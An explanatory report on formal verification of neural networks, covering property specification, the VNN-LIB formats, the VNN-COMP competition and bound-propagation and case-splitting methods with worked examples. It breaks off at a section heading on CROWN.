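# Formal Verification of Neural Networks: Tools, Licences, and Use in Teaching and Production

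## What a neural network verifier is asked and what it answers

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained neural network has a specified property for every input in a given set. If the property fails, the verifier tries to find an input that violates it. The field combines machine learning with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish facts about programs, rather than testing only a sample of their behaviour.

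Much of the interest in verification comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ very slightly from normal ones, often too slightly for a person to notice, but change a network's output a great deal. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, point out that such differences can arise by chance as well as by malice, and argue for rigorous analysis before a network goes into a safety-critical system. A high score on a test set is weak evidence that a network will handle such inputs correctly, because the test set contains only the inputs that someone collected.

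### The network as a fixed function

Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, its weights and biases, until the outputs fit a set of examples. Once training stops, those numbers stay put, and the network is an ordinary mathematical function: a list of numbers goes in and another list comes out. An image classifier, for instance, takes pixel values and returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its decision. (This is the network on paper. A deployed network computes with rounded numbers, in an order that can depend on the hardware, so it is a slightly different function.)

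The function works in layers. Each node in a layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and its bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function in this field is the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. A ReLU node is active in the first case and inactive in the second. ReLUs make the function piecewise linear. Without activation functions, the network would reduce to a single linear formula and be easy to verify.

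A very small network is enough to show most of the ideas:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU nodes. Its output y is the sum of the two nodes' values. The verifier has to determine whether y ≤ 2.5 for every input in this range.

### A property has two halves

A property consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must then meet. In the small example, the input condition is that x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1, and the output condition is y ≤ 2.5. Written generally, for a network N:

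for every x that meets the input condition, N(x) meets the output condition.

Researchers most often check local robustness. The input condition allows every image whose pixels each differ by at most a small amount ε from those of a given image, and the output condition requires that the original class keep the highest score. The same format works for inputs other than images. The standard example in the field is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system for which researchers trained 45 small prototype networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex*. In one, an intruder aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching, and both aircraft are flying fast. The network must not advise "clear of conflict", which means that the pilot can carry on.

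Verifiers look for an input that meets the input condition but breaks the output condition. In the small example, this is a pair x1, x2 with y > 2.5. The approach comes from satisfiability solvers, programs that search for values meeting a list of constraints, and so do the terms for the results, which can confuse newcomers. "Sat" (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists, so the property does not hold, and "unsat" means that the verifier has proven the property.

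### Four outcomes

A user gives a verifier an instance, which consists of one network, one property and one time limit. A run can end in four ways.

| Outcome | Usual output | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | unsat | No input in the set breaks the property, provided the verifier is right |
| Violated | sat, with a counterexample | The property is false, and here is an input that breaks it |
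| Unknown | unknown | Nothing either way: the tool's methods were too weak for this instance |
| Timeout | timeout | Nothing either way: the time ran out first |

Neither a timeout nor an "unknown" is evidence that the network violates the property. A longer run or a faster machine may resolve a timeout, but an "unknown" from a tool that has exhausted its methods requires another tool or a narrower property.

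Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a bare "unsat" can't be checked this way, which is why wrong "unsat" answers worry people most. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scoring rule that gives 10 points for a correct answer, gives none for an unknown, a timeout or a crash, and deducts 150 for any incorrect answer.

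### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, is sound but incomplete. It first searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes limits that the network's outputs cannot exceed on the input set. When those limits satisfy the output condition, the true outputs must satisfy it too, and the tool returns "unsat". But the limits are cautious, and sometimes too loose to show whether the condition holds. In the small example, bounding each ReLU term separately gives only y ≤ 4, which doesn't settle whether y ≤ 2.5. The tool would then have to return "unknown" even for a true property. *FAME* (2026), a paper on provable explanations of network decisions, describes the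 same "don't know" state as a drawback of this kind of over-approximation.

SobolBox, by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, errs in the other direction. It treats the network as a black box, evaluating many well-spread points and then using optimisation methods to search further in the regions with the most extreme outputs. Any violation it finds is real, but the true range of outputs may be wider than the range it found. It returns "unsat" when the range it found contains no violation, and its own description calls those answers "high-confidence but unsound". Searching for counterexamples without a means of proving that none exists is called falsification.

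Authors use "complete" in different ways. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it confirms every true property. By that definition, a tool that only searches for counterexamples and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, although it also confirms many false properties. Brix and colleagues say that this kind of search is not complete, because failing to find a counterexample does not imply that the property holds. Their usage fits the definition given earlier in this report, which Katz and colleagues prove that their method satisfies.

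Soundness is usually proved for a method, but the program that implements the method can still contain bugs. Such bugs have led several well-known verifiers to report false properties as proven.

### Why trying many inputs does not settle the question

Suppose someone tests the small network by hand. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) both give y = 2, (0, 1) gives 1, and (−1, 0) gives 0. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 takes 40,401 evaluations and finds no value above 2. The maximum is exactly 2, so the property is true, but the grid does not prove it because it leaves out every point in between. One could soundly close the gaps by working out how steeply y can rise from one grid point to the next, but that would be a proof about the function, which the samples were supposed to replace.

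Grids also quickly become impractical as the number of inputs grows. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and the same 201 values per input would make about 328 billion points. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. Even with only two values per input, the number of combinations has 925 digits.

A cleverer search follows the network's gradients toward a violation. Such attacks find counterexamples well in practice, but they can still miss some. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to misclassify inputs chosen in advance while behaving robustly on the inputs around them. They then attacked the networks from 1,000 random starting points, with 5,000 steps from each, and ran a second suite of attacks. The attacks still missed 206 of the planted counterexamples. These networks are tiny, taking only 10 to 75 input values, so size does not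 explain the misses. On the two networks examined closely, the counterexamples lay extremely near the decision boundary, on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classified correctly.

Zhou and colleagues built these cases to be hard to find and kept only the ones that survived, so the figure of 206 doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces such counterexamples. The cases do show that a long and competent search can find no counterexample even when the property is false.

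### Why proof is hard

Each ReLU is either active or inactive. Fixing that choice for every ReLU makes the network linear, and standard methods can then solve the remaining problem quickly. But n ReLUs can produce 2^n cases, which means four for the small example and about 2 × 10^90 for a single ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs.

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that no shortcut is likely to work for all networks, because the verification problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm is fast in every case for any NP-complete problem, and a fast algorithm for one would yield fast algorithms for all of them. The argument starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula. Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any such formula into a ReLU network that can reach a certain output only if a satisfying assignment exists.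 A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

The published proof had holes, which Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired. Truth values are 0 or 1, whereas network inputs can be anything in between, so the construction needs a component that rules out the values in between. The original component let them through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

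z = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which equals zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and nowhere else. They also corrected the other half of the proof, which has to show that a counterexample, once guessed, is quick to check. Katz and colleagues had guessed the input itself, without showing that one could always write it down compactly. Sälzer and Lange guess which ReLUs are active and leave the rest to linear programming. A useful corollary drops out: if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, verification takes only polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

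Sälzer and Lange found that the problem stays hard even with a single layer and a single output, and an expanded version of their paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the result to networks that use only ReLU activations. All these hardness results concern the worst case. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs during the search, which left few enough cases to make real proofs possible.

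### From one solver to a yearly competition

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle perhaps a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Proving properties of networks with 300 ReLUs was a large step, and many groups followed with their own methods and tools. Soon dozens of papers were appearing each year. Researchers caused several of the field's difficulties themselves. They often introduced a new benchmark along with a new method and could tune the method to it, and practitioners had little basis for choosing among the tools.

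The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, began in 2020. The first edition had no winner, and teams ran their tools on their own machines, which had from 4 to 40 processors, so their running times were not comparable. In 2021 the organisers ran every tool themselves on rented hardware of equal cost, and introduced common file formats for networks and properties. In 2022 they automated the process, and required any tool that reported a violation to produce the counterexample if others disputed it. The competition has run every year since. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 3,618 instances, on networks ranging from a few hundred parameters to 138 million.

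### Verifying a network is not the same as using AI to prove things

The word "verification" also appeared in much other AI news in 2026. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Lean's user community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

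In both cases a neural network helped to write a proof about something else, either prime numbers or conventional software, so neither result establishes anything about Claude. A neural network verifier checks the network itself. The verifier is usually a conventional program that people wrote, but a team at Stony Brook University entered the 2026 competition with Vibecheck, a verifier that they had created in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Although an AI wrote Vibecheck, the tool still examines some other network.

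### Who uses these tools, and what they need

Researchers mostly want to know whether a new method beats the old ones. They need common benchmarks, repeatable runs, and code they can examine and change. For example, Bright, from the University of Kent, is designed to let users add their own rules for splitting a problem into cases. An unfinished tool that handles only a few kinds of network can serve this purpose well.

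Teachers need a tool that students can install quickly and understand from the inside. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026), a workshop tutorial on an established verifier, starts with a one-line installation and then shows every constraint of a tiny network on a single slide. Kaulen intended SuperSimple partly for education too, and it needs neither a graphics processor nor a paid licence. Speed on large networks hardly matters in a classroom, but registering every student for a commercial component can take up the first session.

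An industrial engineer typically has one particular network and a requirement that somebody else has set. The tool has to read that network, have a licence that permits commercial use, and produce a result that a reviewer will accept. The engineer also has to be able to use it without help from its developers. Brix and colleagues observe that many of the most successful tools combine several strategies, each with its own settings, that performance can vary greatly with those settings, and that choosing them well is difficult without detailed knowledge of the tool. Competition teams may tune their tools to each benchmark, so an engineer who runs a tool on an unfamiliar network without such tuning may see much weaker performance than the rankings suggest.

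## Turning a requirement into a property the tool can read

An engineer usually receives a requirement in words, such as "a little sensor noise must not change the estimate much", but a verifier requires a formula about lists of numbers. To write that formula, someone has to decide how much noise counts as a little, which inputs it affects and how far the estimate may move. The verifier cannot check whether those decisions were good.

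### Six kinds of property

In the formulas below, N is the network, x is an input and Nⱼ(x) is output number j.

Local robustness starts from one known input x̂, which the network puts in class k:

if |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then Nₖ(x) > Nⱼ(x) for every other class j.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define robustness by how far the output moves: if x is within ε of x̂, then N(x) is within δ of N(x̂). This definition also works for networks that estimate a quantity. For classifiers, it can disagree with a definition that requires the decision to stay the same, because scores may move a long way without changing the decision, or a small movement may change it when two classes are nearly tied.

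An output range property sets limits on both sides of the network:

if l ≤ x ≤ u, then a ≤ N(x) ≤ b.

The small example from the previous section is of this kind, with only an upper limit on the output.

If-then rules look similar, but someone who knows the application chooses the region. In the ACAS Xu rule against advising "clear of conflict", the region R has an intruder close by and almost straight ahead. ACAS Xu gives the advice with the *lowest* output, so with "clear of conflict" as output 0 the rule becomes:

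if x is in R, then Nⱼ(x) < N₀(x) for at least one other advisory j.

Monotonicity compares two runs of the same network. Raising one input i, with all the others held still, must not lower the output:

if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and the other inputs are equal, then N(x) ≤ N(x′).

Equivalence compares two networks, often an original N and a compressed or retrained version M:

for every x in the set, |N(x) − M(x)| ≤ δ.

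A weaker form requires only that both choose the same class.

Stability concerns a network that controls something, such as a drone. Write g(x) for the state that follows x after one step under the network's control. Engineers look for a function V that is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step, like a store of energy running down. Such a V is a Lyapunov function, and the condition to prove is:

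if c₁ < V(x) < c₂, then V(g(x)) < V(x).

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark in the 2026 competition uses rings of this form for a simulated quadrotor. The benchmark models the quadrotor's motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate it, so any proof applies to the network's approximation of the physics.

### Writing the small example as a file

Most verifiers read two files. One contains the network in ONNX, a common format for trained networks. The other contains the property in VNN-LIB, the field's standard format for properties. For the small network with inputs between −1 and 1 and the requirement y ≤ 2.5, the body of a VNN-LIB 2.0 file looks like this:

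```
(declare-network small
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

Numbering starts at zero, so X[0] is x1 and X[1] is x2. The last line often surprises newcomers because it asserts y > 2.5, the negation of the requirement y ≤ 2.5. An input satisfies all the assertions only if it is in range and breaks the requirement, so "unsat" means that no such input exists and the requirement is proven. That is the right answer here because y never exceeds 2. If the limit were 1.9 instead of 2.5, the right answer would be "sat", with a counterexample such as (1, 1).

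Negating a robustness property takes more care. The property requires class k to score higher than class 0 *and* class 1 *and* every other class, so its negation is that class 0 *or* class 1 *or* some other class scores at least as high as k. If the "and" is kept by mistake, the query describes an input on which every other class scores at least as high as k, and "unsat" proves only that k always scores higher than at least one of them.

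*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that the type "real" explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, as many tools do anyway. Someone who wants an answer about the deployed network's rounded arithmetic writes a type such as float32 instead.

### An aircraft component's remaining life

Collins Aerospace, which has also studied formal methods with the European aviation regulator, contributed a more realistic case to the competition. Its networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical aircraft component from sensor readings taken over a short period. With a good estimate, an airline can service the part when needed rather than on a fixed schedule. The three networks differ in size, take 400 to 800 inputs, and output only the estimated remaining life.

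The robustness properties start from recorded flight data. Between 2 and 16 of the inputs may change, by 5% to 40% depending on the property, and the estimate must stay close to its original value. The several hundred other readings keep their recorded values, so the properties don't cover noise on every sensor at once. A violation at 40% isn't necessarily a fault, because readings that far from the originals may describe a part in a different condition.

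For monotonicity, Collins shifts readings by 5% to 20% from a recorded point. A reading that indicates more wear, for example, should not lengthen the predicted life. Because the recorded point is fixed, one can compute the network's estimate there in advance and write it into the file as a number. This local form is therefore much easier to state than the general one, in which both inputs vary. Finally, the if-then properties give ranges for certain inputs and require the estimated life to fall in an expected range.

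In 2026 the benchmark had 62 instances. According to Ladner and colleagues, seven tools solved all of them, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for the other 17, so the benchmark is easy for current verifiers. Choosing percentages and ranges that mean something to a maintenance engineer was harder.

### What version 1.0 left out

VNN-LIB 1.0 allowed only one network, with one input array and one output array, so it could not directly express equivalence, or monotonicity between two varying inputs. It could not specify number types. It also had no official grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different files. The format was verbose too. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property for a network with 792 inputs that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

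People got round these limits by changing the network. The LinearizeNN benchmark is about a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. Its proposers had approximated the controller by simple linear formulas and wanted to prove that the approximation stays within a margin:

Ax + b + L ≤ N(x) ≤ Ax + b + U.

Here the limits on the output depend on the input, and the format could not express such limits. So the proposers added a connection that carries the inputs around the network to its output side, followed by a linear layer that computes the formula.

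The ml4acopf benchmark uses a network that predicts how to run an electricity grid, and tests how badly a prediction can violate the grid's physical constraints. Those constraints involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB does not have, so the benchmark builds the whole calculation into the network as extra layers. A verifier therefore has to bound trigonometric functions as well as ReLUs.

Roy and colleagues object to the similar practice of merging several networks into one file before verification. The verifier then checks a different file from the one that runs in the product, and when the merged file holds two copies of the same network, it cannot reuse its analysis of the first copy for the second. An error in the added layers could also make a false property look true.

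### What version 2.0 adds

Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia announced version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard on 14 December 2025. It allows several networks in one query, several inputs and outputs per network, conditions on values inside the hidden layers, and explicit number types (Daggitt, 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*). These additions make monotonicity straightforward to express. The following query concerns x1 in the small network and omits the limits on both inputs, which are the same as before.

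```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))

(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (== A[1] C[1]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

The phrase "equal-to f" means that both declarations refer to the same network file. The assertions then describe a pair of inputs for which x1 goes up, x2 stays the same and the output goes down. Both ReLU terms in the small network grow with x1, so no such pair exists and the answer is "unsat". For equivalence, "isomorphic-to" marks two networks with the same structure but different weights, as is usual after retraining. Roy and colleagues expect these hints to make verification much faster, because a verifier can reuse results from one network on the other.

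Arithmetic remains limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the sines and cosines of ml4acopf still have to go into the network. LinearizeNN's extra layers should no longer be necessary, since an assertion can now compare an output with a formula in the inputs. It is unclear whether version 1.0 already allowed such comparisons. Roy and colleagues say both versions have the same arithmetic, but Ladner and colleagues count linear constraints among the things 1.0 lacked, and there is no official grammar of 1.0 to settle it.

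The new standard also has a precise mathematical meaning, which Roy and colleagues wrote out in Agda, a language in which a computer checks proofs. Without an agreed meaning, nobody can prove that a tool interprets a file correctly. But ONNX has no such definition. Cordeiro and colleagues found only one sentence in its documentation explaining the convolution operator, one of the most common in image networks. Roy and colleagues therefore took the meaning of the network as given and defined the rest of VNN-LIB 2.0 on top of it.

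### Adoption by July 2026

Benchmark authors adopted version 2.0 quickly, and all 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came in both versions. In the extended track, four of the six benchmarks existed only in version 2.0, including tests of monotonicity and equivalence-style comparisons on ACAS Xu networks. Those four contain 200 instances, less than 6% of the competition's total.

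Tool support for version 2.0 lagged somewhat. Ladner and colleagues report that developers could handle most of the 2.0 files and used the old version when they met something unfamiliar. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, gained support for several networks and inputs, while SobolBox still read only version 1.0, which the organisers want to drop in 2027.

An engineer with a 2.0 file still needs to know which tools will accept it. The VNN-LIB project has started a database that installs each registered verifier, records which features the tool reports, and lets users search for the features they need. For older tools, the project's VNN-LIB Python package can convert a query to the form used in earlier competitions.

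### Is verification a programming language problem?

Even in version 2.0, a VNN-LIB file is closer to machine code than to a requirement. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that this is a central weakness of the field, which has focused on faster algorithms and treated the specification language as an afterthought. They describe three ways the verified property can differ from the intended one. People train a network toward one mathematical version of a property and then verify another, and researchers have found such mismatches even for plain robustness. The verifier may analyse a network that uses exact numbers, while the product runs one that uses rounded numbers. And most networks sit inside a larger program whose requirements are in units such as metres and seconds, while the network receives rescaled values. They propose a single language in which the user states the property once, with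 compilers that translate it for training and verification.

Vehicle is an attempt at such a language. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, demonstrate it on a car that must stay on a straight road in a gusty crosswind. The road extends 3 metres to either side of the centre line and the sensor may be wrong by 0.25 metres, so a car on the road never produces a reading beyond 3.25. A network receives the current reading a and the previous reading b, and returns a change in sideways velocity v. The user writes:

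if |a| ≤ 3.25 and |b| ≤ 3.25, then |v + 2a − b| < 1.25.

The network does not take metres, however. The program around it first squeezes readings from the range −4 to 4 into the range 0 to 1, so that a becomes a′ = (a + 4)/8, and likewise for b. The user includes this conversion in the specification and Vehicle does the algebra. The limits of ±3.25 turn into 0.09375 and 0.90625, and 2a − b turns into 16a′ − 8b′ − 4. An absolute value can be too large in two directions, so Vehicle produces two queries, one for each way of breaking the rule:

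16a′ − 8b′ + v ≤ 2.75

16a′ − 8b′ + v ≥ 5.25

If neither has a solution, the rule holds. Daggitt and colleagues then used the rule in Agda to prove that the car never leaves the road, however long it drives, provided the wind shifts by at most 1 unit per time step. The verifier checks only the network, and the Agda proof covers the wind, the sensor and the car's motion.

Vehicle can also generate a training penalty from the same text, which pushes the network toward the rule but doesn't guarantee that the network will satisfy it. For verification, Vehicle calls only Marabou, according to its *Verifying a specification*. It can also write VNN-LIB files, but users must then run another verifier on them. Daggitt's June 2026 talk, *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, listed VNN-LIB 2.0 as the output format and named the proof systems Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra in addition to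 Agda.

CAISAR, from CEA-List, focuses more on supporting many tools. Its language derives from WhyML, an existing language for verifying ordinary programs. The user names a network file, a data file and a value of ε, and states as a goal that the network is robust around every entry in the data. CAISAR translates this for each tool. Its change log lists the verifiers α,β-CROWN and nnenum, and also AIMOS, which only tests. When a property involves several networks and fits certain patterns, CAISAR 2.0 generates one merged ONNX file with part of the property built in. This automates the old workaround of editing the network by hand, but the objection that the verified file differs from the deployed one still applies. Besides ACAS Xu and handwritten digits, CEA-List's *AI robustness and safety characterization software* mentions a weld inspection case at the carmaker Renault.

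Several of the people who make the programming language argument also build these languages, so they can be expected to favour them. The car example still supports their argument, because few people would get 0.09375 and 5.25 right by hand every time, and nobody could review the result without redoing the algebra. But a better language cannot make a hard property easier to prove. Daggitt and colleagues say that Vehicle accepts only what Marabou could already handle. It rejects products of two variables, for instance, and statements of the form "for every y there is an x". For one robustness check on one image, a short script that writes the VNN-LIB file is probably enough.

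### When the requirement is about meaning

Daggitt and colleagues also concede that Vehicle is hard to apply to language and vision, where nobody has a clear definition of a correct answer. In the safeNLP benchmark, for example, a chatbot should recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, so that it can answer honestly, and should recognise medical questions, where bad advice could do harm. It should do both however the user phrases the question.

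A requirement such as "however the user phrases it" has to be expressed in numbers before a tool can check it. The benchmark uses sentences from two datasets and variants of each, made by changing characters, changing words or, with the help of the language model Vicuna, rewording the whole sentence. Another model, Sentence-BERT, turns sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that each variant becomes a point in a 30-dimensional space. For each sentence, the benchmark defines the smallest box that contains all the variants. The property is that a small classifier assigns every point in that box to the right class.

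The classifier has only 128 hidden nodes, so proofs are feasible, and the 2026 competition allowed 20 seconds for each of 1,080 instances. But the box only approximates the meaning of a sentence. It may exclude a rewording that nobody generated, or include a sentence with a different meaning, for which the proof would then guarantee the wrong answer. Most points in the box presumably correspond to no sentence. The proof also does not cover Sentence-BERT, which determines where every sentence lands. Researchers call the difference between the proven property and the intended requirement the specification gap. The gap is narrower for ACAS Xu, because "1,500 to 1,800 feet away" is already a range of numbers.

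### Common mistakes

Most errors in a property file produce no error message. The verifier gives a correct answer about the wrong property.

| Mistake | What the verifier then looks for | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper limits swapped, so the input set is empty | A violation where there are no inputs | "Unsat" almost at once, whatever the output condition |
| Input set too small, often through wrong units | A violation among nearly identical inputs | Every instance proven, suspiciously fast |
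| Outputs in the wrong order, or highest confused with lowest | A violation of some other rule | "Sat" on ordinary inputs that the network handles well |
| Negation forgotten | An input that obeys the requirement | "Sat", with a "counterexample" that is perfectly acceptable |
| "And" where the negation needs "or" | An input on which every other class at least ties with the right one | "Unsat" even where a simple attack finds a misclassified input |

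Forgetting to negate the requirement is worst when the network violates it on every input. Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 2.5, the user writes it in the file unchanged, and the network's output always exceeds 2.5. No input meets the condition in the file, so the verifier correctly returns "unsat", and the user wrongly believes the requirement has been proven.

Units cause trouble because networks, including those for ACAS Xu, rarely take raw measurements. An ε of 1/255 is one step of brightness for a network that expects pixel values from 0 to 1, but only 1/255 of a step for one that expects 0 to 255. Sometimes the input set is deliberately small. The MetaRoom benchmark, on recognising objects from a moving camera, includes movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof at that scale can be useful for comparing tools, but it gives little assurance about a robot driving through a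 room.

The checker for version 2.0 catches out-of-range indices and mismatched number types. It cannot catch two inputs of the same shape declared in the wrong order, because the standard matches declarations to the network by position, not by name. Some tools also need the layout of an array. NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* tells users to state the order of the dimensions when they import a network.

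A few quick tests find most of these errors before a long run. If the user deletes the output condition, any input in the set is a solution, so "unsat" means that the set is empty. If the user moves the output limit to a value that the network is known to exceed, the verifier should return a counterexample. Running the network on that counterexample and converting the numbers back into feet, pixels or sensor readings shows whether the file describes the situation the requirement was about.

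## How verifiers reach a proof: bounds and case splitting

Most verifiers alternate between two operations. They compute a limit that the network's output cannot exceed on a set of inputs. When that limit is too loose to settle the property, they divide the problem into cases and compute a limit for each one. The small network from the first section needs both operations. With names for its intermediate values, it looks like this:

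z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2

h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)

y = h1 + h2

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the requirement is y ≤ 2.5, and the true maximum of y is 2.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, computes a lower and an upper bound for each node in turn. Since x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, z1 and z2 lie between −2 and 2. A ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of the range gives 0 to 2 for h1 and for h2. Adding the two ranges gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 4. The upper bound of 4 is correct but too loose to show that y never exceeds 2.5.

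The slack comes from the last addition. h1 reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), and h2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1), but interval arithmetic adds the two maxima as if a single input could produce both. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives a starker example: if x lies between −1 and 1, intervals put x − x between −2 and 2, although it is always 0. The method is imprecise but very fast, needing only about twice as much computation as running the network once.

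Even loose ranges are useful because they show which ReLUs make verification difficult. A node whose input range lies entirely above zero is active for every input in the set, and one whose range lies entirely below zero is always inactive. Researchers call these nodes stable, and both kinds behave linearly. The difficulty comes from unstable nodes, whose ranges straddle zero. Both nodes of the small network are unstable.

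### A straight line above each ReLU

Between z = −2 and z = 2, the graph of a ReLU runs flat at 0 and then climbs to 2. A straight line joining the two ends, called a chord, never lies below the graph:

h ≤ (z + 2)/2

For any range from a negative l to a positive u, the chord is h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Using it for both nodes gives

y ≤ (z1 + 2)/2 + (z2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel because the calculation keeps formulas in the inputs instead of just numbers, so it preserves how z1 and z2 both depend on x2. A limit of 3 is better than 4 but still doesn't prove y ≤ 2.5. The remaining error comes from the chords. At the input (1, 0), z1 and z2 both equal 1, so each ReLU returns 1, but each chord allows 1.5.

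### Splitting on the sign of a node

The error disappears if a node is fixed as active or inactive, so the verifier checks the two cases separately. Suppose it splits first on the sign of x1 + x2.

- If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and y = h2 ≤ 2. This case is finished.
- If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 + x2 exactly. The second node still needs its chord, so y ≤ x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 ≤ 3. This case remains open.

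The verifier now splits the open case on the sign of x1 − x2.

- If x1 − x2 ≤ 0, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.
- If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, then h2 = x1 − x2 and y = 2x1 ≤ 2.

Every input belongs to at least one of the three finished cases, and y never exceeds 2 in any of them, so the property is proven.

This method is called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, bounds each one, removes those it can prove, and splits the rest on another unstable node. It stops when the list is empty or it finds a counterexample. The splitting must end because the number of ReLUs is finite, but in the worst case the verifier has to check all 2^n combinations described earlier. The small network has four combinations, but the verifier needed only three cases because the first required no second split. In a large network, a verifier succeeds only if it can prove most cases long before fixing every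 node.

The first split also left the overall limit at 3, because the overall limit is the worst limit among the open cases. A long run can therefore look stuck even though it has already finished much of the work.

### Zonotopes and star sets

Like chords, zonotopes preserve how hidden values depend on the inputs, but they represent the whole set of possible values at each layer, so a tool can read off both limits at once. In a zonotope, each value is a centre plus a weighted sum of shared quantities called noise symbols, which range independently from −1 to 1. In the small network, the inputs are the noise symbols x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2. These expressions are exact, whereas intervals would show only that both values lie between −2 and 2.

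A ReLU is not linear, so the zonotope has to enclose its graph in a band between two parallel lines. The upper line is the chord, and the lower one has the same slope and passes through zero. Each unstable node needs a new noise symbol to say where in the band its value lies:

h1 = ½(e1 + e2) + ½ + ½e3

h2 = ½(e1 − e2) + ½ + ½e4

Adding them gives y = e1 + 1 + ½e3 + ½e4, which ranges from −1 to 3. The upper limit matches the chord calculation, but the lower limit is worse than the 0 from plain intervals because the band dips below zero. PyRAT runs intervals alongside its zonotopes by default and keeps the better limit, which gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 3 here.

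The shared symbols help most when a property compares two outputs. Lemesle and colleagues consider y0 = 3e0 + 2e1 − 2 and y1 = e0 + 2e1, and require y0 ≤ y1. Taken separately, y0 ranges from −7 to 3 and y1 from −3 to 3, and because these ranges overlap, they can't show whether the requirement holds. But y0 − y1 = 2e0 − 2 is never positive, so it does hold. A classifier's scores usually depend on many of the same hidden values, so this situation is common in robustness checks.

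A star set has a centre and a list of directions, and adds linear inequalities that the symbols multiplying those directions must satisfy. For an unstable ReLU, it can therefore include h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z together with the chord, and these three inequalities enclose the ReLU's graph in a triangle. The set no longer includes negative values of h, so y lies between 0 and 3. However, computing a limit requires linear programming, the standard method for maximising a linear formula under linear constraints, whereas a zonotope needs only a sum of absolute values. Lemesle and colleagues use a close relative, the constrained zonotope, and replace the exact linear program with an estimate that takes less computation and is still a valid limit.

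Star sets also allow an exact analysis. The tool cuts the set in two at z = 0 and follows both pieces, instead of enclosing the ReLU in a triangle. This case splitting produces the complete set of reachable outputs. If the property is false, the verifier NNV can use the pieces to find every input that violates it, as Ladner and colleagues describe, while most tools return a single counterexample.

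The triangle cannot lower the limit below 3 because it treats each node separately. The inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 2 holds for every input and would be enough to complete the proof, but neither node's triangle implies it. Some verifiers derive such joint constraints for small groups of nodes, which takes more computation.

### CROWN and its two extensions

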